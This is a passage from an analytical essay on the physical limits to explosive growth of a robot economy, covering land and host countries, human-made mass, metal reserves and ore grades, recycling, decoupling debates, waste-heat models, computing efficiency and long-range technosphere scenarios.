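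Voters in one country can't protect land in another. Many rich countries make it hard to build factories, power plants and even homes. An interviewer suggested to Shulman that such rules might prevent explosive growth, but Shulman thinks they would mostly move it to other countries. China and Dubai have built whole cities quickly, and a government that let a robot economy build on its territory could become enormously rich. If the United States held back and the United Arab Emirates could multiply its income by a hundred, he expects the Emirates would go ahead. Other states would then face pressure to follow, for the money and because the host might gain a military advantage.

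The argument is convincing about where growth would start, because only one government has to be willing and several have already written rules to attract foreign industry. It is less convincing about how far growth could go in a small state. The United Arab Emirates covers about 84,000 square kilometres, so solar panels over the whole country would supply 3.3 TW, roughly 20 times what it uses now but only a sixth of world energy use. A hundredfold rise in income would need imported power, reactors, or much more economic output per joule.

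Larger host countries could support more growth. Saudi Arabia has room for about 86 TW of solar power, 2.1 doublings above present world energy use, and Australia has room for about 300 TW, or 3.9 doublings. Beyond that, builders would need the consent of many governments or have to move out to sea. Shulman points out that most of the Earth's natural resources lie in international waters, where no state's planning rules apply.

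The host country would keep most of the profit, while the heat and the changes in rainfall would spread to everyone. In the climate simulations, panels in the Sahara dried out the Amazon, where people would have had no say in the project. Shulman suggests that if heat becomes the limit, governments might divide heat quotas by population, past economic contribution, or a mix of the two. A quota based on population would give a crowded country with little land something valuable to sell. But the states with the most room to build would have to agree to it, and they would gain the most by refusing.

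## Human-made mass and the supply of materials

Even with enough land and sunlight, industry would need materials, and almost no new matter reaches the Earth. People have already turned a great deal of rock into buildings, roads and machines, which by about 2020 weighed as much as all life on the planet.

Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues (2020), in *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass*, estimated the mass of the solid, lifeless objects that people have made and still use. They counted people and livestock as living matter. They sorted the objects into concrete, aggregates (such as the gravel under roads), bricks, asphalt, metals, and a remainder of wood, glass and plastic. Concrete and aggregates make up most of the mass.

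The biomass estimate combines forest inventories, satellite data and 15 computer models of vegetation. All living things weigh about 1.1 trillion tonnes without their water, give or take 16 percent, and about nine-tenths of that is plants. The total has changed fairly little since 1900. Human-made mass was about 35 billion tonnes in 1900, or 3 percent of biomass, and has lately doubled about every 20 years. The figures for human-made mass after 2014 are extrapolations.

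Elhacham and colleagues show in a supplement that the crossing date depends on what one counts. The ranges are one standard deviation, so the true year has roughly a two-in-three chance of lying within them.

| Comparison | Year of crossing |
|---|---|
| Objects in use, against dry biomass | 2020 ± 6 |
| The same, plus waste since 1900 | 2013 ± 5 |
| Objects in use, plus the carbon dioxide people have added to the air | 1996 |
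| Objects in use, plus mine waste, earthworks and dredging | 1975 |
| Objects in use, against biomass with its water | 2037 ± 10 |

The comparison shows the scale of industry, though Elhacham and colleagues call it partly symbolic. It doesn't mark a limit, because concrete comes from rock, and the top kilometre of rock under the land weighs about 360,000 times as much as everything people have built. Weight is also a poor measure of damage. People have halved the mass of the world's plants since farming began, according to the same study, and most of that loss involved very little concrete.

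Later work has changed the total only slightly. In *Weighing the global built environment*, Haberl, Baumgart and colleagues (2024) multiplied the volume of the world's buildings, taken from satellite maps, by typical weights per cubic metre and got 547 billion tonnes for 2019, with a range of 391 to 672 billion. That is about half of all human-made mass, which they put at 1,033 billion tonnes in 2015. An older estimate for 2015 was 960 billion, so the revision would move the crossing about two years earlier. More revisions are likely, because a review of 32 studies, described in REMASS's *Quantifying material stocks in long lived products* (2025), found substantial disagreements about the same stocks.

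### What people extract each year

World material use rose from 92.1 billion tonnes in 2015 to 115.1 billion in 2022, or 14.4 tonnes per person, according to the UN's *Responsible consumption and production*. At that growth rate, it would double in 22 years. Statista's *global extraction of the four main material groups* repeats an older, somewhat lower series, with 31.1 billion tonnes in 1970 and an estimated 107 billion in 2024. The four groups are plants, fossil fuels, metal ores, and other minerals such as sand and stone.

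People eat, burn or throw away much of this within a year. REMASS says that more than half goes into building and maintaining long-lived objects, while Glazunova, writing for Circle Economy, puts the share at 38 percent. Elhacham and colleagues find that, after subtracting what people demolish, human-made mass grows by about 30 billion tonnes a year. For each person on Earth, that is more than their body weight every week.

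These totals leave out most of the rock that miners and builders move. Evans reports an IEA estimate that supplying fossil fuels and critical minerals alone required more than 115 billion tonnes of raw material in 2024, over half of it for coal. The IEA and UN figures match only by coincidence, since the IEA's includes waste rock but excludes crops, sand and gravel. *Delineating the Technosphere* (Galbraith, Al Faisal and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that machines move about 320 billion tonnes of earth a year, around ten times as much as rivers, wind and other natural processes.

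The UN Environment Programme projected in 2024 that material use could reach 160 billion tonnes a year by 2060, according to the Ecologic Institute (2025). If material use doubled every year, it would rise from 115 billion to 160 billion tonnes a year in about six months.

### Mass per watt

Dividing 1.1 trillion tonnes by 20 TW gives 55 kilograms of human-made objects for each watt of energy use. If that ratio stayed the same while energy use doubled twelve more times, human-made mass would grow 4,096-fold, to 4,500 trillion tonnes. That is about 30 tonnes on every square metre of land, equivalent to a layer of concrete more than 12 metres thick.

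There is enough rock for twelve doublings of human-made mass, which would take only about 1 percent of the top kilometre, but solar power on land could not support that many. At the 6 PW ceiling for solar power on land, the load would be 2.2 tonnes per square metre, equivalent to a layer of concrete about 90 centimetres thick. The pace of building would be a problem much sooner, because doubling all human-made mass in a single year would mean building about 37 times as fast as people do now.

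History gives little reason to expect mass per watt to fall by itself. Over the past 75 years, energy use has doubled 2.6 times, while a 20-year doubling time implies 3.75 doublings for human-made mass, so mass per watt has more than doubled. *Unveiling patterns in human dominated landscapes*, a study of American buildings and roads, notes that global human-made mass has grown almost exactly in line with economic output. The Circularity Gap Report (2026) finds that output per tonne of material used has hardly risen in a decade.

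These trends describe an economy that builds for people, though, and robots wouldn't need to copy most of what it builds, measured by weight. Nearly nine-tenths of the mass of buildings is housing, according to Haberl and colleagues, who warn that homes can't always be distinguished from workplaces in satellite data. The buildings they class as non-residential weigh only 33 billion tonnes. Galbraith and colleagues estimate that vehicles, ships, machinery and everything else that moves make up less than 2 percent of human-made mass, or about 20 billion tonnes. Together, the non-residential buildings and movable things weigh about 2.7 kilograms per watt, a twentieth of the present ratio. A robot economy would also need some roads and railways, which are part of the transport infrastructure that makes up a third of human-made mass.

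Binder's solar power system is much lighter still. He lists the amounts of nine elements needed for its film, batteries and power lines. For 6 PW, these amounts total 194 billion tonnes, less than a fifth of the mass of what people have already built. Aluminium, oxygen and the other elements he doesn't list would bring the total to very roughly 300 billion tonnes.

| Part of the economy | Mass per watt | Mass per square metre of land at 6 PW |
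|---|---|---|
| Everything people have built | 55 kg | 2.2 tonnes |
| Machinery, vehicles and non-residential buildings | 2.7 kg | 110 kg |
| Binder's power system, listed elements only | 0.03 kg | 1.3 kg |

The film saves so much because it weighs only 100 grams per square metre, about a hundredth as much as an ordinary glass panel, and has to last only one year. The comparison favours Binder because his figure leaves out the factories, robots and computers that would use the power. A whole robot economy would fall between the last two rows.

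Where it falls decides whether materials run short. If an economy needs *m* kilograms of a material per watt and the Earth can supply *M* kilograms, the material lasts until power use reaches

$$P = \frac{M}{m}$$

Halving *m* adds one doubling, as does finding twice as much ore. The first and last rows of the table differ by a factor of 1,700, or 10.7 doublings, which is more than the 8.2 that solar power on land allows. Estimates of how much ore exists rarely differ by a factor close to 1,700.

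### The elements in a solar power system

Total weight can hide a shortage of one ingredient, so Binder compared the amount of each element his system needs with figures from the US Geological Survey and others for how much the world has. The amounts below are in millions of tonnes. The last column shows how much power the reserves could support, calculated by dividing them by the mass per watt.

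| Element | 100 TW | 1 PW | 6 PW | Reserves | Resources | Power that reserves support (TW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18 | under 0.2 | – | 60 |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 91 | 541 | 6.3 | over 90,000 | 70 |
| Tin | 1.2 | 12 | 74 | 6 | – | 490 |
| Nickel | 26 | 259 | 1,550 | 140 | over 350 | 540 |
| Copper | 88 | 884 | 5,270 | 980 | 1,500 | 1,100 |
| Lead | 6.1 | 61 | 361 | 95 | over 2,000 | 1,600 |
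| Iron | 2,750 | 27,500 | 164,000 | 87,000 | over 260,000 | 3,200 |
| Zinc | 2.1 | 21 | 125 | 240 | 1,900 | 11,500 |
| Carbon | 374 | 3,740 | 22,300 | 1,000,000 | over 7,500,000 | 270,000 |

Caesium and iodine run short first, at about 60 and 70 TW, less than four times present energy use. Both go into the perovskite layers that absorb the light. Binder thinks perovskites without caesium should be possible. The sea holds plenty of iodine, but at only about 0.06 grams per cubic metre, so getting enough for 1 PW would take 1.5 million cubic kilometres of seawater, nearly 40 times what all the world's rivers carry in a year. A builder would more likely switch to silicon panels, which need neither element.

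Binder puts the limit for tin near 1 PW. Present tin reserves would cover about half of that, as would present reserves of nickel, which he doesn't single out. His batteries use nickel in one electrode.

By his figures, copper reserves would run out at 1.1 PW and resources at 1.7 PW, with panels covering less than a third of the land. He writes that copper would become a constraint only once panels covered most of the land, but this is right only if miners also find the undiscovered copper that geologists expect, which would bring the total to 5 or 6 billion tonnes.

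Aluminium is missing from the list, although the power lines depend on it. Lines 1,000 kilometres long would need about 3 grams of aluminium per watt, or 17 billion tonnes for 6 PW. Making that much would use up roughly all known bauxite, the usual ore. But aluminium makes up 8 percent of the Earth's crust, and ordinary clay contains a lot of it.

### Reserves, resources and ordinary rock

A reserve is ore that companies have measured and could mine at a profit today. Resources also include ore that is too poor, deep or remote to be worth mining now but might be later, and some estimates add undiscovered deposits. Totals based on crustal abundance, the average share of an element in ordinary rock, are far larger but do not account for the cost of mining.

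Reserves are more like a working inventory than a measure of how much of a material exists. Exploration costs money, so companies have little reason to prove more ore than they can sell in the next few decades. Higher prices and better methods also turn resources into reserves. World copper reserves were about 280 million tonnes in 1970. Miners have since extracted more than twice that amount, yet reserves have grown to 980 million tonnes. Caesium is about as common in the crust as tin, but tin reserves are some thirty times larger. This is partly because caesium rarely forms rich deposits, and partly because there is so little demand for it that few people look for more.

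This is a good reason not to treat the last column of the table as a set of fixed limits, but it gives less assurance that new reserves could be found fast enough. Copper reserves would last about 43 years at the present mining rate of 23 million tonnes a year. If mining doubled every year, they would last five years, and 5.5 billion tonnes would last seven and a half. Prospectors would then have months to replace a reserve, rather than the decades they have now.

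### Poorer ore

Miners usually dig the richest ore first. In 1900 copper ore contained about 2 percent copper, and today it contains about 0.5 percent, so each tonne of metal means digging and crushing 200 tonnes of ore. The energy, equipment and waste per tonne of metal all grow roughly in proportion to the rock handled:

$$\text{mining cost per tonne of metal} \propto \frac{1}{\text{ore grade}}$$

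The energy used in smelting doesn't rise in the same way when ore grades fall, because mills first turn both poor and rich ore into a concentrate of about 30 percent copper. One study of 34 metals therefore found a gentler rise for the whole process, with halving the grade adding about 50 percent to the energy per tonne of metal.

Nearly all the copper people have ever mined is still in use, so doubling the stock of equipment takes about that much new copper, some 800 million tonnes. Binder combined this figure with estimates of how much copper exists at each ore grade.

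| Size of the economy | Copper in the poorest ore mined | Ore per tonne of copper | Mining equipment per tonne of copper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.5% | 200 tonnes | 1 |
| 2 times | 0.37% | 270 tonnes | 1.3 |
| 5 times | 0.25% | 400 tonnes | 2.0 |
| 10 times | 0.15% | 670 tonnes | 3.3 |

He expects mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc together to need two to three times as much equipment per tonne over the first several doublings, and mining iron to need about 1.5 times as much. That would lower the maximum growth rate of the economy he describes from 0.79 to about 0.77 a year and lengthen each doubling by about eight days. The effect is small because mining accounts for only about 4 percent of what goes into new equipment, and because the economy consists largely of steel, whose ore is abundant. He considers even this an overestimate, since manufacturers would switch to cheaper materials.

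The calculation is convincing, but it only covers growth to a tenfold economy, or 3.3 doublings. Copper may become much harder to get soon afterwards. The geologist Brian Skinner argued in 1976 that scarce metals occur in two separate forms. Some of the metal sits in grains of its own minerals, which a mill can separate from crushed rock. The rest is scattered atom by atom through the crystals of common rock, and can be freed only by breaking down the whole rock chemically. For copper, the boundary is at a grade of about 0.1 percent, and below it the energy per tonne may jump by a factor of 100 to 1,000, a barrier that iron and aluminium don't have.

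Even that increase might not stop a solar economy from growing. Producing copper now takes about 37 megajoules per kilogram, and Binder's system uses 0.9 grams of it per watt. If the energy rose by 100 to 1,000 times, each watt of capacity would take between five weeks and a year to generate the energy used to produce its copper. An economy could still double every year at the lower end of that range, but at the upper end it could do so only without most of the copper.

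Fossil fuels are depleted differently because people burn them instead of accumulating them. Binder estimates that building a second copy of the world's capital with today's methods would take 700 to 1,000 billion of the remaining 1,500 billion barrels of oil, and that an economy five times as large would need more oil than remains. Gas and coal would last longer. At 6 PW, plastics for the solar film would use much less, about 2 percent of the carbon in fossil fuel reserves.

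### Metals that are harder to scale

Miners get some metals only as by-products, so a higher price does little to increase their supply. Nearly all cobalt comes from copper and nickel mines, whose owners decide how much to dig based on the prices of those two metals. Rare earth elements occur together in fixed proportions, so a company that wants dysprosium, which keeps strong magnets working at high temperatures, has to mine 50 to 100 times the dysprosium's weight in other rare earths. A robot economy could do that and throw the rest away, but it would need many magnets for its robots' motors, and magnets made without rare earths are only about a tenth as strong.

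Iridium is scarcer still. Miners produce 7 or 8 tonnes a year, and one common type of machine for splitting water into hydrogen and oxygen needs about 400 kilograms per gigawatt. A terawatt of these machines would use more than 50 years of production. An older type needs no iridium, so the shortage does not limit hydrogen production as a whole.

A reader of Binder's essay calculated that extracting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the world economy produces. The claim is plausible for gold. Ordinary rock contains a few thousandths of a gram of gold per tonne, so producing today's 3,600 tonnes a year would mean processing more than a trillion tonnes of rock.

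But industry needs very little of that gold. Most of it becomes jewellery or sits in vaults, and electronics manufacturers use only about 300 tonnes a year. People already own more than 200,000 tonnes. If electronics manufacturers doubled their use every year, this stock would last nine years, provided the owners were willing to sell. Industry uses a larger share of silver. Today's silicon panels contain a good deal of it, but manufacturers can replace most of it with copper, and Binder's film contains no silver.

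Substitution is the best general answer to these shortages. For example, aluminium can replace copper in cables, motors and transformers. An aluminium cable needs 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current, but weighs half as much, and most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Motors and transformers with aluminium windings are about 1.3 times as large. The main cost of making aluminium is electricity, about 15 megawatt-hours per tonne, which a solar economy could supply.

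Nickel could come from the seabed. Lumps of metal-rich rock lie loose on the Pacific floor between Hawaii and Mexico, at depths of 4 to 6 kilometres. They contain about 270 million tonnes of nickel, almost twice the reserves on land and enough for roughly another petawatt of Binder's system. As of 2025 nobody had mined them commercially, mostly because the International Seabed Authority had not agreed on rules.

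### Recycling, waste rock and water

Recycling can't supply much of a fast-growing economy's material, however good the recyclers are. Objects that wear out this year date from a time when the economy was smaller. If products last *L* years, production doubles every *T* years and recyclers recover a share *r* of the material, then the share of new production that can come from scrap is

$$s = r \times 2^{-L/T}$$

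Scrap can meet at most a quarter of demand if products last 40 years and demand doubles every 20 years, and practically none if products last 25 years and demand doubles every year. Material use is already growing faster than recycling. Resource Media's *Global economy needs ‘fundamental restructuring’ to achieve circularity* reports that the world used 7.3 billion tonnes of recycled material in 2021, up from 7.1 billion in 2018, but that its share of all material used fell from 7.2 to 6.9 percent.

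Binder's one-year film could be recycled much sooner, and old panels could supply half the material for new ones. Without recycling, an economy that doubled every year would use about twice as much of each element as his table lists, so it could double one fewer time. Supplying materials would be harder once growth stopped. Even with 90 percent recycling, a 6 PW system that lasted one year would lose 530 million tonnes of copper a year, 23 times what miners produce today, so its owners would have to switch to longer-lasting equipment.

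They would also have to collect the old film carefully. Each square metre contains only about a tenth of a gram of caesium, which is hard to recover, and about 2 grams of lead. If the old film broke up where it lay and new film replaced it every year, the lead in the topsoil would reach twice its natural level in about two years.

The waste from mining would weigh far more than the power system. At today's ore grade, the copper for 6 PW would come from more than a trillion tonnes of ore, about the weight of everything people have built and as much as coal miners move in 18 years. Almost all of it would end up as tailings, the wet, finely ground rock left after a mill removes the metal. Piled 50 metres deep, the tailings would cover about 13,000 square kilometres, a small area compared with the land under the panels. But tailings can poison rivers, and the dams that hold them sometimes fail.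 A dam collapse at Brumadinho, Brazil, killed 270 people in 2019.

Mills also need roughly half a cubic metre of fresh water per tonne of ore. The same copper would therefore take about 500 cubic kilometres, little more than 1 percent of the world's annual river flow. But much of the world's copper lies in dry places such as northern Chile, where mines already pump desalinated seawater into the Andes. Desalting the water and lifting it 3,000 metres would add roughly a tenth to the energy needed to produce copper, which an economy with plenty of solar power could supply. Mines have to be where the ore is, however, and the people who live nearby would bear most of the effects of the dust, the dams and the competition for water.

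## Whether output can grow without more energy

The limits described so far are measured in watts, square metres and tonnes, but economists measure growth in money. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value of everything an economy produces, with each item counted at its price. Physical output is the number or weight of the things produced, such as robots, houses or tonnes of steel. GDP, physical output and energy use need not rise together. For example, a new dementia pill could add a huge amount to GDP but take hardly more energy to make than an existing pill.

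Abbot and Malani imagine a country called Simplexia, which has a fixed amount of land and produces only housing and entertainment. Its output can grow if builders add more storeys, or if television lets millions watch a performance on one stage. It can also grow if people shift spending from housing to entertainment that uses less land. Economists call such growth decoupling when output rises faster than energy or material use.

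World energy use equals the number of people, multiplied by income per person, divided by the output that each unit of energy yields:

$$P = \frac{N \times y}{e}$$

The growth rate of energy use equals the growth rate of population plus that of income per person, minus that of energy productivity (dollars of output per unit of energy). From 1965 to 2020, population grew by 1.54 percent a year, income per person by 1.73 percent and energy productivity by 1.2 percent, so energy use grew by 2.07 percent. Better energy productivity offset a little over a third of the growth in output.

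Forecasters expect the world's population to stop growing within decades. If it did, and energy productivity kept improving at 1.2 percent a year, income per person could double every 58 years without any increase in energy use. If income kept growing at 1.73 percent instead, energy use would rise by 0.53 percent a year. Abbot and Malani say this would postpone a runaway greenhouse for 1,500 to 2,000 years, though their own formula gives 1,300 to 1,400.

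These figures depend on output per joule continuing to grow by 1.2 percent a year. After a thousand years at that rate, each joule would have to yield about 150,000 times as much output as it does now.

### Murphy's argument and the replies

Murphy, whose boiling date for the oceans came up earlier, thinks this is impossible. His argument that money output must also stop growing has five steps:

1. Energy use on a finite planet has to level off, within a few centuries at most.
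2. Efficiency can't keep improving. Electric motors are already 80 to 90 percent efficient, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit for white light.
3. Further growth would therefore have to come from activities that use few physical resources, such as counselling, gambling and trading art.
4. Food, energy and materials would become a tiny share of the economy. If they made up half of it when physical growth stopped, and GDP kept growing by 2.3 percent a year, their share would be 5 percent after a century and 0.5 percent after two.
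5. People can't live without these goods, and the supply is limited, so they can't become almost free. If they did, one person could buy them all and raise the price. Their share must therefore stop falling, and growth must stop with it.

In one of Murphy's examples, the physical share of the economy falls from 50 percent to 25 percent and stays there, so the economy doubles only once after physical growth ends. If the share could fall to 1 percent, the economy could double 5.6 times. Murphy admits that the 25 percent is arbitrary, but argues that any minimum share would eventually end growth.

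The last step is the weakest. Robin Hanson's *Murphy on Growth Limits* points out that an input can keep a fixed share of income while the economy grows without end. He uses a formula common in economics, called Cobb–Douglas:

$$U = E^{a}\,N^{1-a}$$

Here *U* is how well off people are, *E* is energy, *N* is everything else they consume, and *a* is the share of income they spend on energy. If *a* is 0.1 and energy use stays flat while everything else grows by 2 percent a year, *U* grows by 1.8 percent. Energy never becomes cheap, because its price rises along with incomes. People would have more of everything except energy, so this growth would be real, although Murphy calls it mere inflation.

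Hanson's reply works only if other inputs can replace energy easily enough. Abbot and Malani give a more general formula that includes the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily producers can replace one input with another. The formula reduces to Cobb–Douglas when the elasticity is 1. If the elasticity is below 1, output can never exceed a fixed multiple of the product of energy use and energy efficiency, however much of the other inputs producers have. Murphy would then be right, because output could keep growing with flat energy use only if efficiency kept rising forever.

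Economies have often substituted one input for another. Land use grew by only 0.07 percent a year between 1960 and 2016, while the world economy grew by more than 3 percent a year. Over roughly the same period, aluminium use grew by 4.6 percent a year and lead use by only 1 percent. But farmers got more from the same land partly by using more fertiliser and fuel, and nitrogen use grew by more than 4 percent a year. Energy is harder to replace, since every substitute takes some energy to make or run. Abbot and Malani acknowledge that both formulas can break the laws of thermodynamics. Cobb–Douglas, for example, allows any amount of output from a tiny amount of energy.

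Some of the decoupling in the statistics may also be illusory. Murphy cites research which found that much of Switzerland's apparent improvement came from moving industry abroad. Halloy and colleagues call "green growth" a double fallacy, because thermodynamics limits efficiency and new technology requires materials. That is a good objection to anyone who promises growth while every environmental impact shrinks, but Abbot and Malani claim only that output could grow for a long time on a constant supply of energy.

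Hanson agrees with Murphy that growth must end, but for a different reason. He expects even the design of enjoyable things to reach diminishing returns. At 4 percent a year, the value of a virtual world would multiply by a billion in 529 years. A person would then have to value the later design so highly that they would risk getting a much worse design than today's for a one in two billion chance of getting the later one, and few people would do that. His argument doesn't show when growth would end, and GDP could double several times before this limit mattered.

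### Why the heat limit moves from centuries to never

Abbot and Malani also built a model in which the growth of energy use depends on innovation. Output comes from labour, energy and other capital, and total factor productivity (*A*) measures how well the economy uses all three together. They fitted the model to data from countries that accounted for 94 percent of world output in 2019. The fitted shares were 44.2 percent for labour, 53.8 percent for other capital and 2 percent for energy.

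They then assume that output keeps growing at its recent rate, and calculate how much energy this takes:

$$g_P = \frac{g_Y - g_A - \theta_K g_K - \theta_L g_L}{\theta_P}$$

Each *g* is a growth rate and each *θ* is a share. *Y* is output, *K* is capital other than energy and *L* is labour. Dividing by energy's share of 0.02 multiplies any shortfall in innovation by 50, so if *A* grows 0.1 percentage points a year less than expected, energy use has to grow 5 percentage points a year more to make up for it.

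The growth rate of *A* depends on the number of workers and on a parameter, *β*, that sets how much harder new ideas become to find as knowledge accumulates. In the long run, *A* grows at the growth rate of the workforce divided by *β*. If the workforce grows by 1 percent a year, raising *β* from 1 to 1.1 lowers the growth rate of *A* by only 0.09 percentage points but raises the growth rate of energy use by about 4.5 percentage points.

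| *β* | What it corresponds to | Time until waste heat boils the oceans |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Lowest estimate for any sector | Never |
| 1.0 | Listed American companies | Over 1,000 years |
| 1.045 | Past growth of the world economy | About 300 years |
| 1.1 | Slightly faster diminishing returns | Under 200 years |
| 2.5 | Median estimate across sectors | Under 100 years |

Abbot and Malani conclude that growth might continue for a thousand years or more, but the median estimate in their table is less than a century. Neither should count as a forecast. The short estimates assume that output keeps growing after innovation slows. In their model, raising output by 1 percent with energy alone takes 65 percent more energy. No business would pay for that, so growth would slow long before the oceans boiled.

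Another problem with the "never" is that it requires the workforce to keep growing. If the population grew by 1 percent a year, it would be about 21,000 times larger in a thousand years. At 100 watts each, people's bodies would then give off about 17,000 TW, enough to cause a runaway greenhouse in the more sensitive climate model described earlier. Abbot and Malani themselves calculate that body heat alone would reach the boiling limit in 1,400 years.

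### Other models of growth limited by heat

*Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (Hein and Rudelle, 2020) bases its projection on a historical pattern instead of a theory of innovation. Between 1960 and 2015, GDP rose roughly as energy use to the power 1.48, so when energy use doubled, GDP rose about 2.8-fold. The projection extends this pattern for centuries, and growth stops when the Earth has warmed by 7 degrees, including the warming from greenhouse gases.

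With fusion or power from satellites, and greenhouse warming held to 2 degrees, GDP could grow at 2 percent a year for 447 years, reaching 7,003 times its 2017 level. Without such new sources, the cap is between 1.3 and 14 times the 2017 level, mainly because renewable energy is limited to 23 to 114 TW in this estimate. That is far below the 570 TW that the Chinese assessment found economical on land.

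The highest cap allows 12.8 doublings of GDP from 8.7 doublings of energy use, so energy per dollar would have to fall seventeenfold. This cap is also too high, because Hein and Rudelle leave out climate feedbacks. At the sensitivity used earlier, an economy at the cap, using about 7,700 TW, would eventually warm the Earth by 12 degrees rather than the 5 they allow. Including feedbacks lowers the cap by 1.3 doublings of energy use and 1.9 of GDP.

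In *Waste-Heat and Economic Growth in the Very Long Run*, Curtis and Lugauer (2025) model an economy in which waste heat gradually slows growth. Warming lowers both output and productivity growth, while "heat-saving" technology reduces the heat released per unit of output. In their main case, this technology improves by 0.4 percent a year, compared with 1.9 percent for general productivity. Economic growth eventually falls to 0.4 percent a year, because output can then grow only as fast as heat-saving technology improves. If that technology improved by more than 1.9 percent a year, waste heat would do no damage.

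By 2500, output in the main case is 98 percent lower than it would have been without the damage. People would still have over 150 times today's income, because the undamaged economy would by then be about 8,000 times as rich per person.

The dates in the model are much too early. In the model, waste heat warms the Earth by 1 to 2 degrees by 2100, but energy use growing at 1.5 percent a year would reach only 64 TW by then, enough for about 0.1 degrees. The serious damage should come at least 150 years later. The long-run result doesn't depend on this error. Once heat output has to stop growing, the economy can grow only as fast as it reduces heat per unit of output. This follows from the same arithmetic as Abbot and Malani's identity.

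### Physical floors on efficiency

Making a metal from its oxide means breaking the bonds between metal and oxygen, which takes a minimum amount of energy whatever the method. For aluminium the minimum is about 8 megawatt-hours per tonne, and smelters use about 15, so even a perfectly efficient smelter would produce less than twice as much from the same energy. Recycling metal avoids the energy needed to break the bonds, but a fast-growing economy has little scrap. A motor that is 90 percent efficient could do at most a ninth more work with the same energy.

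Computing has much more room for improvement. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat:

$$E_{min} = k\,T\ln 2$$

Erasing one bit of information takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, this minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) collects figures showing that switching a logic gate in the chips of the time took 30,000 to 30 million times as much.

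Conventional chips can't close the whole gap. To hold a bit reliably, a transistor needs 10 to 100 times the minimum energy, and a simple multiplication switches at least 30 transistors. Chips also spend energy charging the wires between transistors, and the energy per centimetre of wire hardly falls as chips shrink. Ho and colleagues estimate that conventional designs could become about 200 times as efficient as those of 2023, or 7.6 doublings. At the recent pace of one doubling every 2.7 years, this would take about 20 years. The estimate could be wrong by several doublings, since their range for the transistors alone spans a factor of more than 3,000.

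Landauer's minimum applies only to erasing information. An ordinary AND gate outputs 0 for three different pairs of inputs, so the inputs can't be recovered from a 0, and losing that information releases heat. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) describes reversible computing as the only way around the limit. Reversible gates keep enough information to reconstruct their inputs, and their circuits recover most of the energy they use. A program can copy out its answer and then run backwards to clear its memory. Reversible computing takes extra memory and steps, and its circuits waste little energy only if they run slowly, so doing the same work in the same time takes more hardware.

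Carsten Herrmann-Pillath argues in *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025) that "rapidly tightening" thermodynamic constraints rule out explosive growth from AI. Real computers can't reach Landauer's minimum, as he says, but a 200-fold improvement and eight doublings of solar power on land would still allow a great deal of growth. He also argues that more efficient computers will lead people to use more computing and more total energy. That would bring the heat limit closer, but the economy would still be growing as it approached the limit.

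### Ten scenarios for the next thousand years

The Kardashev scale ranks civilisations by their energy use, on the assumption that this use keeps growing until it equals all the light reaching their planet, then all the light of their star, then that of their galaxy. *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, by Haqq-Misra and colleagues, tests that assumption with ten scenarios set around the year 3000. The scenarios are meant to help astronomers decide which signs of technology to look for around other stars.

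The researchers paired 16 combinations of economic, political and social systems, such as scarcity under the rule of a few, with 360 combinations of technological features, which made 5,760 possible futures. They removed any that contradicted themselves. Claude, Anthropic's language model, drafted descriptions and arguments for and against each pairing, and the researchers corrected its mistakes and made the decisions. After they merged similar cases, ten remained. They worked out populations, land use and technology for each from a list of human needs.

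A later paper by the same group, also called *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, sets out how much energy each scenario uses and how far its technology reaches.

| Scenario | Energy use (TW) | Reach of technology | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living with the Land | 1 | Earth | None |
| Restoration | 10 | Earth | None |
| Golden Age | 25 | Venus to Neptune | None |
| Ouroboros | 60 | Earth to Moon | Booms and collapses |
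| Big Brother is Watching | 60 | Venus to Neptune | 0.12% |
| Out of Eden | 60 | Whole solar system | None |
| Transhumanism | 100 | Venus to Kuiper belt | None |
| Wild West | 250 | Earth to asteroid belt | 0.26% |
| Sword of Damocles | 630 | Venus to Kuiper belt | 0.35% |
| Deus Ex Machina | 317,000 | Whole solar system | 0.98% |

Nine of the ten scenarios use far less energy than the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The tenth, Deus Ex Machina, uses almost twice as much energy as that sunlight provides, but spreads its use across the solar system, where conscious machines build on the other planets and leave the Earth to people. It is the only scenario with rapid growth and the only one in which machines drive the growth.

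The scenarios are weak evidence about how much energy a future economy would need. The researchers multiplied each population by 75 gigajoules per person a year, slightly less than today's average, so the scenarios' energy figures differ only because their populations do. They used this figure even for the 200 trillion inhabitants of Deus Ex Machina. The researchers assign no probabilities, so the fact that most of the scenarios grow slowly or not at all doesn't make slow growth likely. The scenarios do show that a technological society with little or no growth is at least conceivable.

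### What carries over to a robot economy

A robot economy grows by making more machines, so its growth is physical by definition. It would not gain robots if money changed hands faster or people paid more for art or counselling. Murphy's claim about the price of necessities and Hanson's about the limits of human enjoyment therefore have little bearing on this growth. Abbot and Malani's 2 percent share for energy is also a poor guide, because twice as many machines of the same design need twice the power.

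Herrmann-Pillath objects that productivity matters only relative to what consumers need. But a robot economy could put nearly all its output into new machines, and its owners might want those machines for wealth or military power long after consumers had enough. An owner, a government or the machines themselves would still have to choose growth.

The gradual slowdown in Curtis and Lugauer's model might not happen either. Economists base estimates of heat damage on people, farms and today's businesses, but many machines could keep working in a climate deadly to people. Heat might therefore do great harm to people before it slowed industry much.

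Innovation could speed up if machines did the research. In Abbot and Malani's model, a research workforce that doubled every year would eventually raise productivity by 32 percent a year, even with *β* at 2.5. The economy would then approach the physical floors sooner, but faster innovation would not lower them.

The least improvable processes would soon dominate energy use. Suppose that half of a robot economy's energy goes to computing, which becomes 200 times as efficient, and half to making and moving things, which becomes twice as efficient. Energy per unit of output falls to

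$$\frac{0.5}{200} + \frac{0.5}{2} \approx 0.25$$

of its old value. The same energy supply then supports four times the output, or two more doublings, and nearly all of it goes to making and moving things. Lighter robots would help further, since the floor for aluminium applies to each tonne of metal and not to each machine. An economy that wanted only computation could gain almost the full 7.6 doublings by upgrading its chips, but it would have to stop building so many new machines and spend nearly all its energy on running the ones it had.

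## How many doublings remain and how long they would take

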